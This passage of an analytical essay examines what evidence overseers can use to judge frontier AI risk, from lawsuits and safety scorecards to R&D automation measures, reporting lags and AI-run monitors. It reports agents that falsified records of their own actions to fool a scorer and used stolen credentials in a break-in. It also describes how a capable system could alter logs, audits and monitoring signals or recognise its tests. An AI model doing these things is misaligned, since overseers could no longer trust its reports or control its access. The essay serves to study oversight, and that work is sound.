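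Even if the allegation is true, it is fairly weak evidence about OpenAI's models. A company with nothing terrible to hide might also give a prosecutor as little as its lawyers think it can. OpenAI itself supplied the count of more than 80 incidents. A refusal would be more revealing if other developers had answered the same questions in full, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

The lawsuit could produce better evidence than the complaint contains, because each side in a civil case can normally demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The financial penalties may matter less. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted 80 violations by each of OpenAI's two named organisations, one per incident, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender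 profits and change how it tests models.

An overseer should be careful about counting lawsuits as separate evidence, because several suits based on the same disclosures about Hugging Face are not independent of one another. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That suit concerns harm to users, so it may add new evidence.

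### Turning conduct into a score

Some organisations condense this sort of evidence into a scorecard. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company's total is the weighted average of its marks. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

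The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the practices of each criterion's top scorer would score 54%. The table compares these best practices with the median company.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risk | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve by copying one another. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, even the best practices score badly, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

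Company rankings can depend on how the categories are weighted. Suppose one company scores 60% on governance and 10% on analysis, and another scores 30% on both. With equal weights, the first company ranks higher, with 35% to the second's 30%. If analysis counts three times as much as governance, the first company falls to 22.5% and ranks lower. Stelling and colleagues publish their quotations and reasons for all 780 marks, so a reader who prefers different weights can recalculate the scores.

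The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more of what companies do. Its July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. A panel of experts assigned letter grades based on the evidence. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. None of the seven companies got above a D for its plans to control much more capable systems.

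Critics object that such scorecards measure disclosure more than safety. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this about their own study. They acknowledge that companies may not follow their documented commitments, and that the study assesses whether commitments are present, not how good they are. The July 2025 index, for example, credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. An overseer could not have used that policy to predict the dismissals 15 months later, or to judge afterwards whether they were fair.

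A scorecard can also go out of date quickly. SaferAI published its grades in December 2025, about two months before Anthropic replaced its framework, which had ranked first.

Even so, a low score can be informative. A company that hasn't said who can stop a release may have a sensible private arrangement, but it has given outsiders no reason to think so. High scores are less informative, because any company can hire someone to write a good framework. To find out whether the scores predict anything, researchers would have to compare them with later incidents and account for how hard each company had looked for incidents.

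### Sincere and wrong

The most serious objection to relying on conduct is that an honest company can be wrong about its own systems. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a break-in by its own model, and the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI didn't know about their agents' message board. Even a sincere developer would not have reported either one to an overseer.

Some invented figures illustrate how much a developer's care can matter. Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious fault that careful staff could find, and another 3% have one that nobody can find. A careful company fixes 80% of the findable faults, so 5% of its models remain faulty (2% findable and 3% hidden). A careless company fixes only 30% of them, so 10% of its models remain faulty (7% findable and 3% hidden). An overseer who was certain that a developer was careful could therefore estimate half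 the risk it would assign to a careless one. But studying the developer's conduct could never bring the estimate below 3%, because even careful staff can't find the hidden faults.

That seems to rule out conduct as a sufficient reason to permit a very dangerous system. The usual reply is that an overseer must still decide which companies to believe, because it can't attend every test or read every log. It therefore needs some idea of how much each company leaves out.

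Trust in the developer also affects how much the overseer should infer from an absence of reported incidents. If the developer reports only a fifth of its incidents, that absence is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

An overseer could estimate what share of incidents a developer reports by asking about incidents the overseer already knows of. Suppose victims have privately told a regulator about ten break-ins by a developer's AI agents. The regulator asks the developer for a complete list of incidents without revealing which ones it knows about. If eight of the ten appear, the developer is probably reporting most of what its victims notice. If only two appear, the developer is either hiding incidents or monitoring poorly, and in both cases the regulator should discount its other assurances. A good result would be weaker evidence about incidents that no victim noticed, since the developer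 may have missed those too.

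## Which signals would survive a system more capable than its overseers

So far, most evidence has reached overseers through people who understood at least part of what they saw, such as a security team reading an alert or a researcher who resigned. As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will understand it, and a capable enough system might also mislead them.

How much a system's greater capability matters depends on which of three situations the overseer is in. In the first, delegation, AI does much of the work of building new AI, but people direct it and can still judge the results. In the second, outmatched checkers, AI does better work than its reviewers but doesn't try to mislead them, like an honest surgeon explaining an operation to a patient. In the third, concealment, AI outperforms its reviewers and also has a reason to hide something. For example, its training might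 have rewarded it for breaking a rule, so it would lose by admitting that it had.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic imagines three possible futures: progress stalls, people keep setting the direction while AI does far more of the work, or AI improves itself without people. An overseer would also want to know whether the AI is honest.

### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person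 supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and separate copies of Claude rated the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to measure Claude's own share of the work. While people still understand the tasks, they can check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample themselves. The index also measures work done rather than time saved. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but everyone is waiting for the other three quarters, the company may not be moving much faster.

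For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

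The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic therefore still seems to be in the delegation stage, though its researchers told METR of signs that this could soon change.

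Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling implies something much larger for individual researchers. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally,

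pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same growth in compute, a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour, because each further improvement is harder to find. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but their estimate is weak support. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

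An outsider would probably have missed the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, so chip counts would not have shown it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could conclude that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. To detect the acceleration, METR needed company records, interviews and the scores of unreleased models, which are model-level assurance.

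It also needed an invitation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. According to METR, Anthropic's own public report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

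This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A law with a similar trigger would need someone other than the developer to measure the pace.

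### When the checkers fall behind

Delegating work to AI puts pressure on the people who check it. Suppose a team spends 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The job now takes 28% of the original time, and review takes up 71% of that. The team can speed up further mainly by hurrying the reviewers or letting AI replace them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already found human code review to be its constraint.

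An honest system could help its reviewers by explaining its work and pointing out risks, but it can still be wrong, and staff who can't follow the work won't catch the mistake. Their silence then becomes less informative, even though nobody has hidden anything. In the running example with invented figures, safety staff complain in 60% of cases with a serious problem and 10% of cases without one. If they can recognise only a fifth of the serious problems, and otherwise complain as often as they would about a safe system, they complain in 20% of cases with a serious problem. The likelihood ratio of a complaint falls from 6 to 2. If nobody complains, a 5% chance of a problem falls only to about 4.5%, compared with 2.3% when staff understood the work.

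Evidence also goes out of date faster. Suppose capability, measured by the length of task a system can complete, doubles every four months (about 122 days). During a reporting lag it grows by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ 122 days).

If capability, measured by the length of tasks an agent can handle, doubles every four months, it would grow about 1.6-fold in the 84 days between the Medicare portal incident and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government. An agent that could handle 16-hour tasks at the time of the incident would have a successor that could handle 26-hour tasks before the overseer learned of it. Capability would grow by only 3% over the five days that Hugging Face took to disclose its break-in, but eightfold over the year between annual audits. If AI assistance halved the doubling time to two months, capability would grow about 2.6-fold in 84 days.

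These figures suggest that a reporting deadline reasonable for aircraft may be too long for AI. They don't measure risk, because longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous.

### When silence stops being reassuring

It isn't clear how close today's models are to sustained concealment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of deception. Several studies had demonstrated deception, but in artificial settings where a model might have been imitating a familiar pattern. Better evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, since nobody should test whether a model would escape by letting it do so.

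Some of the agents involved in the 2026 Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions, though in a small way and to fool an automated scorer. They had a reason to conceal what they did, but weren't good enough at it to fool everyone.

A capable system could do much more damage by hiding a problem from several signals at once. Suppose an overseer watches three independent signals, each as informative as the staff complaints were originally. If none of them shows a problem, the chance of a serious one falls from 5% to about 0.5%. But if the system can hide a problem from all three, every likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the chance is still 5%, about ten times what the overseer believes. A fourth signal that the system can also alter would make the overseer more confident without reducing the risk.

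### Putting the signals to the test

The table compares each kind of evidence by whether the system can alter it, whether an overseer can interpret it without understanding the system, and whether it arrives before harm becomes irreversible. The last column shows what would remain useful if the system were hiding something.

| Evidence | Can the system alter it? | Does reading it require understanding? | Does it arrive in time? | What remains under concealment |
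|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Chips, power and suppliers' records are hard to alter; the developer's workload logs are easier | Not for the amount of compute; yes for its purpose | Often, because large sites take many months to build | A limit on the scale of training |
| Process audits | Yes, if AI writes the records or runs the systems that store them | Not for who approved what; yes for whether they were right | Only if the audit comes before the decision | Records the system can't reach, and interviews |
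| Incident reports | It can hide its traces, but not damage that others can see | Little for obvious harm; more for subtle sabotage | After the incident, though a near miss may come before worse | A report of harm, but not the absence of one |
| Deployment monitoring | Yes, by disguising its actions or controlling what it writes | Little for a forbidden command; much for complex work | Yes, if the monitor checks actions before they happen | Blocks on crude or forbidden actions |
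| Developer conduct | Indirectly, through what it tells staff | The staff must understand, even if the overseer doesn't | Sometimes, as with a cancelled release | What people learned from other sources |
| Model-level assurance | It can recognise tests or underperform; its internals may be harder to disguise | Little for a scored task; much for motives and internals | Yes, if testing comes before internal use | Proof that it can do something dangerous |

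Compute accounting does best on the first test. A system inside a company could falsify the utilisation logs, but it would also have to deceive the electricity supplier, the chip manufacturer and anyone checking satellite photographs. A very capable system could do this, though each additional target increases the risk of discovery.

But chip use doesn't reveal intent, and a dangerous use can require few chips. By the earlier estimate for a model with a trillion active parameters, a thousand unauthorised copies would need only about 250 H100s. That is 0.25% of the chips at a site with 100,000, too few to notice from the site's electricity use.

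Audits are more exposed because they depend on documents. An AI agent might change a safety filter, describe the change in a log, and summarise the log for the manager who approves it. An auditor would find that the records agree, but they would all trace back to the agent. Developers could send a copy of each log to a store that their own agents can't edit, preferably at another organisation. This would protect the copy from later changes, but the log could still have been false when the agent wrote it.

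The auditor could also ask the manager to explain the change without AI help. A manager who can only repeat the summary approved the change without judging it. Such an interview would let an overseer test whether people are still making decisions, even when the decisions are too technical for the overseer to assess.

Conduct has the same limitation. A resignation or cancelled release is informative only if people learned something and acted on it. If GPT-6.1 Astra had recognised OpenAI's tests and behaved well, the company would presumably have released it, and OpenAI's conduct would have looked normal. Even the people with the best access may not know much. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI helps the company's research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

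Model tests remain useful for finding danger even under concealment, since a model still can't fake a successful break-in.

### Easier to stop than to permit

Several entries in the last column can show an overseer that something is wrong, but not that everything is all right. Suppose inspectors would find a secret data centre 30% of the time if it existed, and would mistake an innocent building for one only 0.1% of the time. A discovery would have a likelihood ratio of 300 and would raise a 5% suspicion to 94%. Finding nothing would lower the same 5% only to 3.6%.

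A signal can therefore justify stopping a project even if it misses most bad projects. To justify permitting one, it has to miss almost no bad projects (under 2% for the earlier overseer with the 0.1% bar), and concealment makes it miss more.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reaches a similar position through political theory. Rost argues that as AI becomes more capable than its overseers, they lose the ability to follow its reasoning before they lose the ability to intervene from outside. In his comparison of six governance arrangements, disclosure was a good remedy for a sentencing tool whose method was a trade secret, but not for models that can game their own evaluations. He rated all six himself and acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable models may simply be the worst designed.

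Some proposed international agreements rely on this asymmetry by limiting computing power instead of certifying models. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to keep superintelligence from being built prematurely, drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training. Governments could check compliance by tracking chips and their use, without agreeing on what makes a model safe or letting a rival's inspectors test their models. Anthropic has also called for a verifiable global way to slow or pause development, according to The Next Web.

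The limit is hard to set. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could reach that in about 29 days and 100 could in about 290 days, so inspectors would have to keep track of fairly small clusters. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would let them concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips, but would permit much more capable models. As training methods improve, any fixed limit also permits more capable models.

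METR's findings make that last problem look worse, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. A cap on individual training runs would still let its researchers improve their methods. This is presumably one reason the institute's draft would also restrict dangerous research, though that restriction is much harder to verify than a chip count.

A cap on a company's total computing power might work better, and its effect could grow as AI takes over the research. In the simple model Cotra uses, halving the compute for experiments cuts the pace of discovery by 29% if people do all the labour. If AI does all the labour on the same chips, halving the company's compute halves both the labour and the compute for experiments, so the pace falls by 50%. This is only an illustration, and a company would probably respond by running its agents more efficiently.

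The asymmetry doesn't make every alarm a good reason to stop. A halted system may be safe and useful, and a country that stops alone may only help its rivals. An overseer can reduce the harm from a mistake by limiting a system before banning it, for example by keeping it off the internet during an investigation. A system that can alter a signal may also be able to produce false alarms, perhaps until people learn to ignore them. Evidence that the system would have had trouble fabricating should therefore count for more in a decision to stop.

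### Overseers will have AI too

All of this may underestimate the overseers, who will have capable AI of their own. Anthropic already oversees its agents mainly with AI. About 30,000 agents work on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked more than 21,000 of the roughly one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week, and around 50 of these reach a person.

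An overseer could use AI to compare a company's logs with its electricity bills or to search the web for stray agents. The AI wouldn't always need to be as capable as the one it was checking, since some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, anyone can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them, even if only a very powerful computer could have found them.

But judging whether a safety experiment is sound isn't like multiplication. In an experiment described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model reviewed another's actions for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. How often the reviewer succeeded depended on the relative strength of the two models. An overseer may well have the weaker model, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them. If a regulator's model is six months behind, and capability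 doubles every four months, the developer's model is about 2.8 times as capable.

The regulator could borrow the developer's newest model, but that model might share the faults it was supposed to find. An older model from a different company would be less likely to share them, but it would also understand less.

People also have to decide how far to trust the monitor. If Anthropic's staff read a random 300 of the roughly 99,950 flagged transcripts that no person sees each week and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were serious. Nearly 1,000 a week could still be serious. Staff could learn more by planting known sabotage in the agents' work and measuring how much of it reached them. AI-assisted oversight would deserve a good deal of trust if the catch rate stayed high as the agents got stronger and the monitor didn't, but much less if the rate fell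 sharply once the agents were a few months ahead of the monitor.

A different reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *AI as Normal Technology*, is that a system can do only what its access to the world allows, however intelligent it is. A brilliant system that can't send messages, spend money or change files is fairly easy to contain. This is a good reason to doubt that overseers automatically lose control of a system that outperforms them.

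However, companies are giving their systems access because the access makes those systems useful. Anthropic's agents could hardly lead a quarter of its research without permission to run code and change files. Systems can also get access that nobody meant to give them, as OpenAI's agents did when they used stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

An overseer can check what a system has access to without understanding how the system works. The overseer could ask a developer to list everything the developer's AI agents can change without a person's approval, then look for items such as the monitoring software, the stored weights and the permissions. An inspector could also use an ordinary account to try some of the supposedly closed routes. These checks wouldn't reveal a route that only the agents had found, but they would show how much access the developer had deliberately given them.
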